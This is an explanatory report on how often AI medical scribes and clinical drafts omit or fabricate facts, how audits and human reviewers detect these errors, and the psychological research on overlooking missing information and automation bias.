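In August 2026, Fox and colleagues audited much newer software, three commercial scribes. A language model, Claude Opus 5, searched the 565 notes twelve times, eleven times for a particular type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then reviewed each of these, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. The reviewers upheld 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

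Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented some errors. The share of notes with an error falls to 24.8% without the findings about invented identities and dates.

Only 23.1% of the upheld findings were omissions, whereas omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues use for comparison. This doesn't mean that the newer scribes omit less, because the reviewers upheld 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the 1,284 suspected omissions from the dedicated omission search. If they had upheld those omissions at the same rate as fabrications, they would have counted about 316 instead of 78, and omissions would have been the largest category.

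Strict reviewers are more likely to reject suspected omissions because they have to decide whether the note needed the fact, and there is often a defensible reason to say it didn't. When one of the two reviewing models re-examined 40 rejected omissions, it attributed about two-thirds of the rejections to judgements that the fact was unimportant or did not belong in that kind of note. In another quarter, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

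Fox and colleagues then measured how much the strictness of the review mattered. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 suspected errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again under a more lenient instruction. The model now had to uphold an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the notes and the list of suspected errors stayed the same.

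| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

A scribe company could therefore truthfully report errors in about a quarter of its notes or in nearly all of them. Replacing one strict reviewer with another was enough to double the share of notes found to have errors.

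Fox and colleagues don't treat either extreme as the true rate. They showed two clinicians a mixture of upheld and rejected findings without saying which was which. One clinician, an author of the study, accepted 20 of 21 upheld findings, and the other, who was independent, accepted all 12 in a separate sample. Together they also accepted all 13 of the rejected findings they saw. The strict count may therefore be too low, or, as the researchers acknowledge, clinicians may tend to agree with any error suggested to them.

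The reviewer's instruction probably doesn't explain all the differences between audits. In one earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, the same reviewers examined two products, and omissions made up 83% of the errors in one and 54% in the other. Audits can also agree when they use the same unit. In another earlier study, doctors checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them, while Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes. The two teams searched in such different ways that the similar results may be partly luck.

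### A low rate can come from a weak search

Changing the instruction affected which suspected errors counted, but not which ones the searches had found. An omission that all twelve searches missed could not appear in any of the four counts. This matters because language models often fail to detect missing facts, as later sections discuss.

Error counts can differ widely depending on how errors are detected. Fox and colleagues describe a preprint by Bergman and colleagues in which a scribe vendor evaluated its own product in 385 consultations. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software may have flagged many harmless differences, and the two totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

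The same doubt applies to a hospital pilot by Grolleau and colleagues (2026), which Hudon's review includes. Doctors gave feedback on 100 of the draft summaries they received from a system using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reported omissions in 25 summaries, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. If the inaccuracies contradicted the patients' records, they count as fabrications here, and fabrications may have been nearly as common as omissions. Unlike most auditors, these doctors were treating the patients and already knew much of what the drafts should contain. But they were busy and are unlikely to have compared each draft with the whole record, so the true number of omissions could be considerably higher.

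In Lin and colleagues' study, at least one of the two clinicians accepted an average of more than five of the ten omissions the detector proposed for each summary. The study used different summaries and a different standard of importance from the hospital pilot, so it does not show that the pilot's doctors missed anything. It does suggest that doctors can identify many more omissions when they are shown candidates than when they are asked what is missing.

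An audit's error count is roughly the true number of errors multiplied by the share that reviewers find, plus false alarms. Suppose 100 notes contain 60 omissions and 20 fabrications. Reviewers who find 30% of the omissions and 80% of the fabrications will report 18 omissions and 16 fabrications, so the two types of error will seem about equally common. A second team that reads every transcript closely and finds 90% of the omissions will report 54. If the two teams worked for competing vendors whose notes were equally bad, the first vendor's product would look much safer.

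Most audits report more omissions than fabrications. If omissions are harder to find, a weak search can't explain this, because auditors would miss a larger share of the omissions. A broad criterion could explain it, since auditors who expect a note to contain every detail will count many omissions. But omissions also outnumbered fabrications among the errors that doctors rated as serious in both Draper and colleagues' audit and Asgari and colleagues' experiments, so the systems they tested probably did make more serious omissions than serious fabrications.

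The size of the difference is much less certain. To estimate it, researchers would need to know what share of each kind of error their reviewers catch. They can measure this by planting errors in notes and counting how many the reviewers find.

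## What human reviewers catch in tests with planted errors

A researcher who plants errors in a text knows where each one is, so they can calculate the reviewers' *detection rate*, the share of errors they catch. The detection rate means little without the *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound texts the reviewers flag, because a reviewer who flagged every text would catch every flawed one.

In three studies that allow the comparison, reviewers caught almost the same share of omissions as of fabrications. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, repeats the usual view that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, which would mean reviewers should catch a smaller share of them. But each of the three studies had features that could hide a real difference.

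### Four flawed replies to patients

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor worked through 18 messages from patients. Every message came with an AI-generated draft reply, which the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a serious error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

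- a typo in the name of a medicine
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot
- no recognition that a child's symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, which the draft put down to a stomach bug

The first two are factual errors and the last two are omissions. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address each error. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. The detection rate was therefore 25% to 30% for the omissions and 25% to 35% for the factual errors. One doctor corrected all four drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* gives the average doctor's miss rate as 66.6%.

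Seven to nine doctors sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so another four to eight must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have been wrong about these doctors.

Fox and colleagues, whose own work is on AI checkers, cite this result as a sign that machine judges, rather than reviewers in general, have special difficulty with omissions. Four drafts are weak evidence for that. The doctors made 40 judgements about omissions and 40 about factual errors. Even if all 80 were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates would be about 20 percentage points either way, and they were not independent, because the same 20 doctors judged the same four drafts. The test also included only two omissions, and a different pair could easily have given a different result.

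Which omissions a test includes matters even more than how many. Doctors learn both of the missing warnings in training. The symptoms were in the patient's message, so the doctor only had to recognise them and did not have to search a long record for an unexpected fact. The reply about the child also wrongly blamed a stomach bug, which gave the doctor a stated error to object to.

The factual errors were unusual too, because the doctors had no source to check them against. A patient's message doesn't contain the current vaccination advice, so the doctors had to know it already. They therefore looked for both kinds of error in much the same way, by comparing a short text with their own medical knowledge. The argument about pointers and exhaustive searches gives no particular reason to expect a gap between the two in that situation.

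At least 13 of the 20 doctors in the study let a misspelled medicine name through, which is evidence that an error can be hard to catch even when it is on the page.

### Searching a source for missing facts

Bedi and colleagues tested a situation closer to the one in the argument, with reviewers who had the source and were told to look for gaps. They used errors that a language model had made in its summaries of consultations and hospital stays, rather than planting their own. Another model, GPT-5, had prepared the answer key in advance from the human-written summaries.

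Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper each reviewed 25 documents. They read the source and the summary, highlighted any important source sentences missing from the summary, and then edited the summary. In 38 of the 75 reviews, they worked unaided. In the other 37, they also saw flags from software that looks for likely omissions and fabrications.

| Clinician | Omissions highlighted, unaided | Omissions highlighted, with flags | Omissions highlighted or flagged |
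|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 71% | 84% |
| Second | 63% | 76% | 84% |
| Third | 20% | 33% | 68% |
| All reviews | 50.4% | 60.3% | 79.0% |

Unaided, the clinicians found about half the omissions, even though they had the source and knew what to look for. The differences between clinicians were much larger than the effect of the flags.

The 79.0% in the last column includes every omission the software flagged, even when the clinician looked at the flag and did nothing. The clinicians themselves highlighted only about half of the flagged sentences. The fairer comparison is between 50.4% and 60.3%, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

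Even the 50.4% may overstate how well the clinicians detected omissions. They highlighted an average of 33 sentences per unaided review, and only 15.2% of these matched the answer key. The average review took 11.4 minutes, or 8.4 seconds per source sentence, which implies sources of roughly 80 sentences. Someone who highlighted 33 of 80 sentences at random would find about 41% of the omissions, so by this measure the clinicians did only somewhat better than chance.

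The answer key may account for some of the clinicians' apparent errors. For each source, it reflects one person's view, as interpreted by GPT-5, of what the summary should contain. If a clinician highlighted an important fact that this person had left out, it would count as a false alarm. The study can't distinguish clinicians who missed an omission from those who disagreed about what the summary should include.

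The clinicians' edits give a rough detection rate for fabrications. Working unaided, they removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that the source did not support, close to their 50.4% for omissions. But one clinician reported rewriting most of the summaries from scratch, which removes fabrications whether or not the writer has noticed them. The task also favoured detecting omissions, because the clinicians were told to find and mark missing sentences but were not told to mark unsupported ones.

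Clinicians did not always fix the omissions they noticed. According to GPT-5's check of 70 edited summaries, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. The flags helped clinicians notice more omissions but did not make the finished summaries more complete.

At 8.4 seconds per sentence, this kind of review would take about 81 minutes for an average hospital record of 580 sentences.

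### Missing words in radiology reports

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a larger test in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. They planted 64 errors in 50 Chinese emergency radiology reports and mixed these with 50 correct ones. Twelve radiologists checked all 100 reports. The errors included 12 omissions and eight "insertions", which covered wrong or substituted words as well as added ones. The rest were spelling mistakes, confusions of left and right, and slips such as wrong units.

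Individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions. Adding up their results by level of experience gives these detection rates:

| Radiologists | Omissions caught | Insertions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Four seniors | 36 of 48 (75%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Four attendings (mid-level) | 32 of 48 (67%) | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Four residents (in training) | 21 of 48 (44%) | 13 of 32 (41%) |
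| All twelve | 89 of 144 (62%) | 60 of 96 (63%) |

Each radiologist raised a false alarm on only 2% to 8% of reports, so indiscriminate flagging does not explain this result. Experience made a large difference in detecting both insertions and omissions, but detection rates differed little between the two. The senior radiologists caught more insertions than omissions, but there were so few errors of each kind that this may be due to chance.

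But these omissions were easier to find than a fact missing from a summary. A radiology report has a "findings" section, which describes the scan, and an "impression", which gives the conclusion. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the findings describe thickened tissue and fluid in the sinuses, but the impression reads "Normal study". A reader can check that false claim against the findings a few lines above it. In another example, the word "no" is missing from "no fracture", which makes the statement false.

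The radiologists were therefore proofreading short documents for contradictions. The results are good evidence that omissions are no harder to catch than other errors in that task. They provide little evidence about how hard it is to notice that a summary has left out a fact mentioned only once in a long record.

Reviewers can also notice a planted error and decide that it doesn't matter. For *RadMatch* (2026), a method of scoring radiology reports, four radiologists reviewed reports that contained up to seven planted errors, without knowing what the researchers had changed. They rarely raised false alarms, logging only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors. In reports with five to seven, they logged an average of 4.2.

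The researchers designed every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged that 71% of the fabrications they logged were insignificant. If the test had asked only for errors worth correcting, they might have left out many fabrications they had noticed, which would have made their detection rate look far worse.

Of the 1,582 errors the radiologists logged, 57% were fabrications and 9% were omissions. These shares depend partly on how many errors of each kind the researchers planted, so they are not evidence that the radiologists missed more omissions.

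### What doctors change in real drafts

Doctors at work have no list of the errors in an AI draft, but researchers can compare the draft with the version the doctor approved. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, medRxiv, October 2026) describes a trial of this kind. At a paediatric emergency department, researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge papers that staff either assembled from standard templates or edited from a language model's draft. The final analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

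The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 additions (82%) that the child's record did not support, but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations (27%) that the model had expanded wrongly. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and a sentence with the wrong expansion still reads normally. The researchers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential.

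Neither of these figures concerns missing facts, since an unsupported addition and a wrongly expanded abbreviation are both fabrications. Yet the doctors' detection rates for the two differed by 55 percentage points, a far bigger gap than any of the three earlier studies found between fabrications and omissions. Whether omissions seem harder to catch than fabrications may therefore depend on which fabrications a researcher compares them with. Omissions could seem much harder to catch than obvious additions, but no harder, or even easier, than plausible substitutions.

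In favourable conditions, checking a draft can remove most of its errors. *For the record* cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often mistakes one word for another, which probably helps the reviewer because the resulting sentence may not make sense.

Editing doesn't necessarily make a draft more complete. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports on a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 cases, some by hand and some by editing a language model's draft. Raters scored the edited notes at 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for the handwritten notes and 4.34 for the unedited drafts. The physicians apparently removed more useful content than they added, or at least more than the raters liked.

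### An experiment to settle the question

None of these researchers set out to compare omissions with fabrications under the conditions where the argument predicts a difference. To do that, an experimenter would give the same reviewers texts in which some facts had been altered and matched facts removed, and would vary the length of the source and what the reviewers already knew.

Fox and colleagues have released 500 pairs of consultation notes, with transcripts, for testing AI checkers. Each pair consists of a sound note and a copy with a single error. In 298 pairs the copy lacks a fact, and in 202 it has an added or altered one. Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers, so giving these notes to clinicians would be an obvious first step in comparing how well people detect omissions and fabrications. But the removed facts differ from the altered ones, so if clinicians caught more of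 the altered facts, it might be only because those facts were more conspicuous.

A better design would use three versions of every note. For the woman with the cough, the correct version would read "Allergic to penicillin (hives)", the altered version would read "Allergic to ibuprofen (hives)", and the third would have no allergy line. Both flawed notes omit the penicillin allergy, so they expose her to the same main danger. The only important difference is that the altered note contains a claim that a reviewer can check.

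Each reviewer would see only one version of any note, but would encounter both altered and removed facts during the test. Across the group, reviewers would get the intact, altered and removed versions of each fact equally often. The false-alarm rate would be how often they reported errors in the intact versions. Each claim would have a pointer to the relevant passage in the source, so that looking it up took the same few seconds however long the source was.

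The experimenter would then vary three things:

- **Length of the source.** The same note could come with a transcript of 80 sentences or a record of 580 sentences that contains the same facts.
- **Knowledge of the case.** Half the reviewers could watch a recording of the consultation the day before, which would put them in roughly the position of a doctor checking a note about their own patient.
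- **How predictable the fact is.** Some facts, such as allergies, appear in almost every note. Others, such as the weekend the woman spent cleaning out a pigeon loft, do not.

For reviewers who have not seen the consultation, the argument about short and long proofs predicts the following:

| | Routine fact, such as an allergy | Unusual fact, such as the pigeon loft |
|---|---|---|
| Short source | Little or no gap; removed facts may even be easier to catch | Altered facts somewhat easier to catch |
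| Long source | Little or no gap; removed facts may even be easier to catch | Altered facts much easier to catch |

Removed facts may be easier to catch than invented ones in the first column, because a missing allergy line stands out, whereas "Allergic to ibuprofen" looks normal. Biro and colleagues' missing warnings belong in the top left cell, where the argument implies the near-equality they found. Reviewers who had watched the consultation should show a smaller gap for unusual facts, since some would remember details such as the pigeons.

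A reviewer should get credit only for identifying the error, because the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study often edited a flawed draft without fixing the error. Reviewers would also need a written criterion for what belongs in the note, and general instructions to check it, with no special request to look for omissions. After the test, the experimenter could show them each error they missed and ask whether it needed correcting. This would separate reviewers who never noticed the pigeon loft from those who noticed it and thought it didn't belong in the note.

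The test would also have to be much larger than the earlier ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between detection rates of 50% and 35%, an experimenter needs about 170 judgements on altered facts and 170 on removed facts. Repeating this for two lengths of source and two levels of knowledge takes 1,360 judgements on flawed notes, or about 23 for each of 60 reviewers. If they also judged an equal number of sound notes and spent ten minutes on each note, every reviewer would work for nearly eight hours. The test would need even more judgements than this, because judgements by the same reviewer tend to resemble each other and because comparing routine facts with unusual ones splits the data again.

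Running the test on translations would avoid most arguments about which facts belong in the text. *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025) describes a suitable setting. It compared ChatGPT-4o translations of children's free-text hospital discharge instructions, produced with and without human involvement, with professional translations in six languages. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the quality of the finished translations. If the researchers also altered some sentences in the machine's drafts and deleted others, they could see which of these errors the human revisers caught.

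In either version, software should record which passages of the source the reviewers open. Suppose they caught removed facts as often as altered ones, even when the facts were unusual and the source was long. If they had hardly opened the source, the likely explanation would be that reviewers don't use the advantage a visible claim gives them. If they had looked up the visible claims in the source and there was still no gap, the argument would be wrong about how people review texts.

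## Why readers overlook missing information and trust fluent drafts

Psychologists have described how people often overlook what is absent and often check a machine's output too little, a tendency called automation bias. Either tendency could lead a reviewer to approve a flawed draft. Overlooking absences would make reviewers miss more omissions than fabrications. Automation bias would make them miss more of both, so it can't explain why omissions are harder to detect unless it weakens checks for omissions more than checks for fabrications.

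### A diagram with half its branches removed

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed people a diagram, called a fault tree, of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some participants saw a tree with only three of the six named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch on their diagram.

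People who saw the full tree put 39% of failures under the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% under "other". When the researchers removed those three branches, "other" should have risen to 46.8% if people had taken account of what was missing, but it rose only to 14.0%.

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted | "Other" in fact | Part of the missing share that moved to "other" |
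|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree. But only 29 mechanics took part, and even they moved less than half of what they should have.

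The instructions had told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities, but this general warning was evidently not enough to make people think of what was missing. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. A doctor who reads a summary that omits some of a patient's problems might similarly conclude that the patient is healthier than they are.

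People's estimates in the experiment may have been wrong for more than one reason. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Under the availability explanation, people underestimate causes that don't come easily to mind. Ambiguity presumably means that people can file the same fault under different branches, and credibility presumably means that they trust whoever drew the tree to have listed the main causes. Only availability involves a failure to think of what is missing. If credibility were the main reason, the remedy would be to make readers less trusting.

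### Learning from a missing symbol

Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) compared presence and absence more directly. They showed people a series of cards with four symbols on each, asked them to work out what made a card "good", and told them after each guess whether it was right. The good cards had a triangle for some participants and lacked one for others. Rassin (2023) reports in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* that people needed an average of 17.8 cards to discover the rule when it depended on the triangle's presence and 62.9 when it depended on its absence.

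Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect. One explanation is that people can recognise a symbol in front of them, but have to recall a missing one from earlier cards. Another is that countless things are missing from any card. Both are plausible, but Rassin points out that nobody has tested them.

The effect can be much smaller in other tasks. Rassin describes an experiment by Richardson and Massel (1982) in which the same people learned both kinds of rule and needed 39 trials for a present feature and 59 for an absent one. In Rassin's own test, 82 students looked at pages that each showed ten groups of symbols, some with a picture of a cat. They had to work out which symbol's presence or absence predicted the cat. On average, they solved 2.93 of the five problems about presence and 2.52 of the five about absence. Only 40% of the students did better on presence, while 40% did equally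 well on both and 20% did better on absence.

Rassin's students had no time limit and could compare all ten groups side by side, so they did not have to remember earlier cards. This may be why the effect was so small. A reviewer with the source open next to the draft is in a similar position, while one working from memory is closer to the people in the 1980 experiment.

A clinic probably couldn't use a test like this to pick reviewers who are good at noticing gaps. When 66 students took it twice, five weeks apart, the correlation between their two scores was only 0.34.

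### Searching for a missing line

In both of those experiments, people had to discover which absence mattered. In *Search Asymmetry*, Treisman and Souther (1985) told people what to look for and still found a difference between searching for a feature and searching for its absence. Eight students searched for a circle with a short vertical line through it among plain circles, or for a plain circle among circles with lines. The displays had 1, 6 or 12 circles, and half had no target.

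With each additional circle, students took about 4 milliseconds longer to find the line, but about 20 milliseconds longer to find the circle without one. When every circle had a line, they needed about 39 milliseconds per circle to confirm that none was plain. They also missed the plain circle in 13.9% of the largest displays that contained it, while error rates in all other conditions were below 4%.

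Treisman and Souther explain that the visual system can register a line somewhere in the display without identifying which circle it belongs to. To find a circle that lacks the line, people have to attend to one circle after another. If there is no plain circle, they have to check them all, which fits the roughly doubled search time.

The experiment looks like a small version of the problem of checking that nothing is missing, but the comparison with text has limits. A fabrication in a medical note doesn't stand out the way a line does among plain circles, so the reader has to check each claim to find it. An omitted allergy also appears nowhere in the note, while the circle without a line is still on the screen. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that absences are harder to find, but we can't use it to estimate how large the difference would be for someone reviewing a summary.

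### How a description changes what readers expect

Consumer research comes closer to the situation of someone reading an incomplete text. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) gave 171 students four comments about a bicycle. Some students read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, while others read about its components, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds, the researchers took the comments away and asked the students to list the features that matter most in judging any bicycle.

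The answer should not depend on which comments a student read, but students listed an average of 2.25 of the four features they had just read about and only 1.23 of the four in the other description. The 18 students who knew most about bicycles listed 2.22 and 1.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few experts, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Without written criteria for what a text should include, a reviewer has to decide while reading, and the bicycle experiment suggests that the text influences that decision. A note that details a patient's cough, fever and chest examination may lead the reader to think about infection and not about allergies. This effect does not hide a fabricated dose in the same way, because the reader can check the dose against the source whatever they think the note should contain.

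Incomplete descriptions can also leave people too confident. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues summarise their earlier experiment, in which people with little or moderate knowledge of cameras judged a camera about as favourably, and as confidently, after reading about a few good features as after reading about many. They became more cautious only when the researchers made them aware that important information was missing.

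Readers may be more likely to overlook missing information after a delay. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Sansone (1991) gave people a favourable description of a bicycle that did not mention its durability. People who judged the durability a week later rated it higher, and with more confidence, than those who judged it straight away. They had apparently forgotten that the description omitted it. A doctor who signs a backlog of notes on Friday may likewise find it harder to remember whether anyone asked Monday's patient about allergies.

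In later experiments, the bicycle researchers found two ways to reduce the bias. People gave less weight to the features in front of them if they had thought about their criteria before reading, or if they also saw a second product with a different set of features. Reviewers could use the first method by deciding what a note should contain before they open it.

### Asking people what is missing

More recently, Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026), in *Making Absence Visible*, tested whether people report absences without being asked. They showed 100 people bar charts about political regimes, incomes and energy production. Each chart compared an unnamed place, "E1", with the world average or with a few real countries or regions. E1 was always an extreme case that lacked, or nearly lacked, some of the usual categories. For example, it might produce no hydroelectric power.

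The researchers first asked an open question about how E1 compared with the rest of the chart. They then showed the same charts again and asked what seemed to be missing or unusually small.

| Comparison shown | Answers that mentioned an absence, open question | Answers that mentioned an absence, direct question |
|---|---|---|
| World average | 30.7% | 88.0% |
| A few countries or regions | 50.0% | 91.3% |

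The jump probably overstates how much better people became at noticing absences. Asking what is missing prompts people to name something missing, and the direct question always came second, when they had already seen the chart. A language model classified each answer by whether it expressed an absence. No chart in the experiment showed E1 with every category in normal amounts, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. People may also have noticed an absence the first time but not thought it worth mentioning.

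The results for the open question are easier to interpret. Everyone saw a chart with something missing, but at least half of the answers didn't mention it. People did better when they saw a few examples than when they saw an average. Ben Shoshan and colleagues suggest that examples make viewers work out what a typical case contains. If the same is true of text, a reviewer might notice more gaps after reading a few complete notes than after reading a general description of a good one.

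Alerting people can also help with card-and-symbol problems. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence* (2014), the feature-positive effect became smaller when participants were told that the solution might lie in something absent. This instruction was more specific than the fault-tree instructions, in which participants were told that the list was probably incomplete but weren't asked to search for the missing causes.

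These findings may help explain why the reviewer studies in the previous section found so little difference between omissions and fabrications. Bedi and colleagues told their clinicians to look for missing sentences, and Biro and colleagues' doctors had to notice missing warnings that they had been trained to expect. Direct instructions and expert knowledge are two of the conditions under which people in the psychological experiments noticed absences best. A doctor who skims a note for anything odd, without a list of what it should contain, might be much worse at spotting omissions than either group.

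### Automation bias and the other "omission error"

The standard demonstration of automation bias is a simulated cockpit experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Students carried out several flying tasks at once, including watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced events they needed to respond to. The aid was usually right, and the students could check it at any time against the gauges, which were always right.

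On a few occasions, the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. On other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, and many students followed it.

In research on automation, an operator makes an *omission error* by failing to act when the machine gives no alert, and a *commission error* by following a wrong instruction from the machine. In the rest of this report, an omission is a fact missing from a text. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both can apply to the same event.

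Suppose a clinic adds a checker that flags doubtful sentences in AI-written notes. If the checker doesn't flag the invented dose of amlodipine and the doctor signs the note, an automation researcher would call this an omission error by the doctor, although the fault in the note is a fabrication. If the checker wrongly flags the penicillin allergy as unsupported and the doctor deletes it, the doctor has made a commission error that creates an omission in the note. So the 41% of unannounced events that students in the simulator missed is not an estimate of how many omitted facts a reviewer would miss.

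Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that attention plays a central part. People with several things to do give less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Their account suggests that a doctor with a full waiting room will check a draft less carefully than the same doctor with a free afternoon, even if the doctor's opinion of the software has not changed.

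Checking a scribe's note for omissions takes longer than checking a cockpit alarm, because the doctor has to go back through the conversation, while a pilot can glance at a gauge. If people check less even when it takes only a glance, they are unlikely to check more when it takes ten minutes.

### Trust in text written by language models

Recent experiments on how readers respond to fluent machine-written text have mostly asked for ratings. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with a background in machine learning three abstracts for the same research paper. The paper's authors wrote one, and the language model Llama 3.1 8B produced the other two, one from the full paper and one by editing the authors' abstract. Some participants knew which was which, and others had to guess.

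Participants who guessed who had written an abstract were confident but could not reliably tell the versions apart. Overall, participants rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully machine-written ones lowest. They also gave higher ratings to abstracts they believed a human had written.

Readers rated their trust in the research as well as the abstract, and the research was the same in all three versions. So the model's editing seems to have made readers trust the research itself more. Better wording is one likely reason, but the model may also have changed the content, for instance by removing a qualification or stating a result more plainly.

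The experiment gives only mixed support to the idea that people trust machines too much. Readers marked abstracts down when they believed a model had been involved, and the abstracts written entirely by the model did worst. Readers seem to have trusted polished versions of human text. Many AI-drafted notes are closer to the fully machine-written abstracts, and the doctors who review them know that AI drafted them.

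Akpinar and colleagues also asked readers to rate how comprehensive the abstracts were, for example by asking whether they agreed that the abstract communicated the main conclusions effectively. A reader can agree with this without knowing what the paper concluded. An abstract that left out an awkward result might score as well as one that included it, or better if it was easier to follow. The ratings therefore measure whether a text seems complete, not whether readers can find what is missing.

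Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes another experiment, in which Alessa and colleagues assigned 70 people to read either original product reviews or chatbots' summaries of them. Those who read positive summaries said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who read the original reviews.

The summaries may have been more favourable than the reviews, which could explain this result without misplaced trust in AI. Live Science reports that the chatbots changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases. A summary that dropped a reviewer's complaint about battery life would make even a careful reader keener to buy. The experiment shows how an altered summary can affect a decision, but not how well people would detect the alteration, because those who read summaries had no reviews to compare them with.

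Neither experiment was designed to test the effect of time pressure. The best evidence for that effect still comes from older research on people who monitor automated systems while doing something else.

We can't confidently attribute the doctors' high miss rates in Biro and colleagues' study to automation bias either, because the study included no drafts written by people. The doctors might have missed just as many errors in a junior colleague's drafts. To find out, researchers would have to give other doctors the same flawed drafts under a colleague's name.

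### When trust would hide more omissions than fabrications

If readers became less careful in general, omissions would not become harder to find relative to fabrications. Suppose a reader who checks a note properly catches 80% of fabrications and 60% of omissions. If they come to trust the software and properly check only half their notes and approve the rest unread, they will catch 40% of fabrications and 30% of omissions. They miss many more errors of both kinds, but the gap between the two rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10.

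The gap could grow if trust led readers to stop checking for omissions but keep checking for fabrications. This is quite likely when one check takes far longer than the other, as in the earlier example of a 2,000-sentence record, where 20 lookups took five minutes and reading for omissions took 2.8 hours. A busy reader with moderate trust in the software might follow the pointers without reading the full record. They would then catch most fabrications but miss any omission that was not obvious from the summary.

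A reader who trusts the draft even more might not follow the pointers either. They would then lose most of their advantage in detecting fabrications, but might still notice a missing allergy line. If this reasoning is right, the gap would be widest among readers who do some checking and narrower among those who do almost none.

Time pressure could have the same effect even on readers who don't trust the software too much. A doctor who knows that the software drops facts, but has only five minutes, will get more out of 20 quick lookups than out of reading the first 60 sentences of the record. Choosing the lookups is reasonable, and telling the doctor to trust the software less would not help them find the omissions.

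### Whether fluent wording hides a gap

Fluent text may well make omissions harder to notice. A form with an empty allergy box shows that something is missing, but a well-written paragraph that leaves out allergies looks finished. There is a little indirect evidence for this effect. When Fox and colleagues cut facts out of notes to build their test set, they rejected some of the results because the notes no longer read naturally. Removing a fact from finished text can leave a trace, such as an abrupt change of subject. When a language model leaves the fact out from the start, there is no cut to leave such a trace.

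But fluent wording can hide fabrications too, such as the wrongly expanded abbreviations that doctors mostly missed in the trial Yesil describes. If fluent text removes the warning signs of both omissions and fabrications, reviewers will catch fewer of each, though it is an open question which detection rate will fall more.

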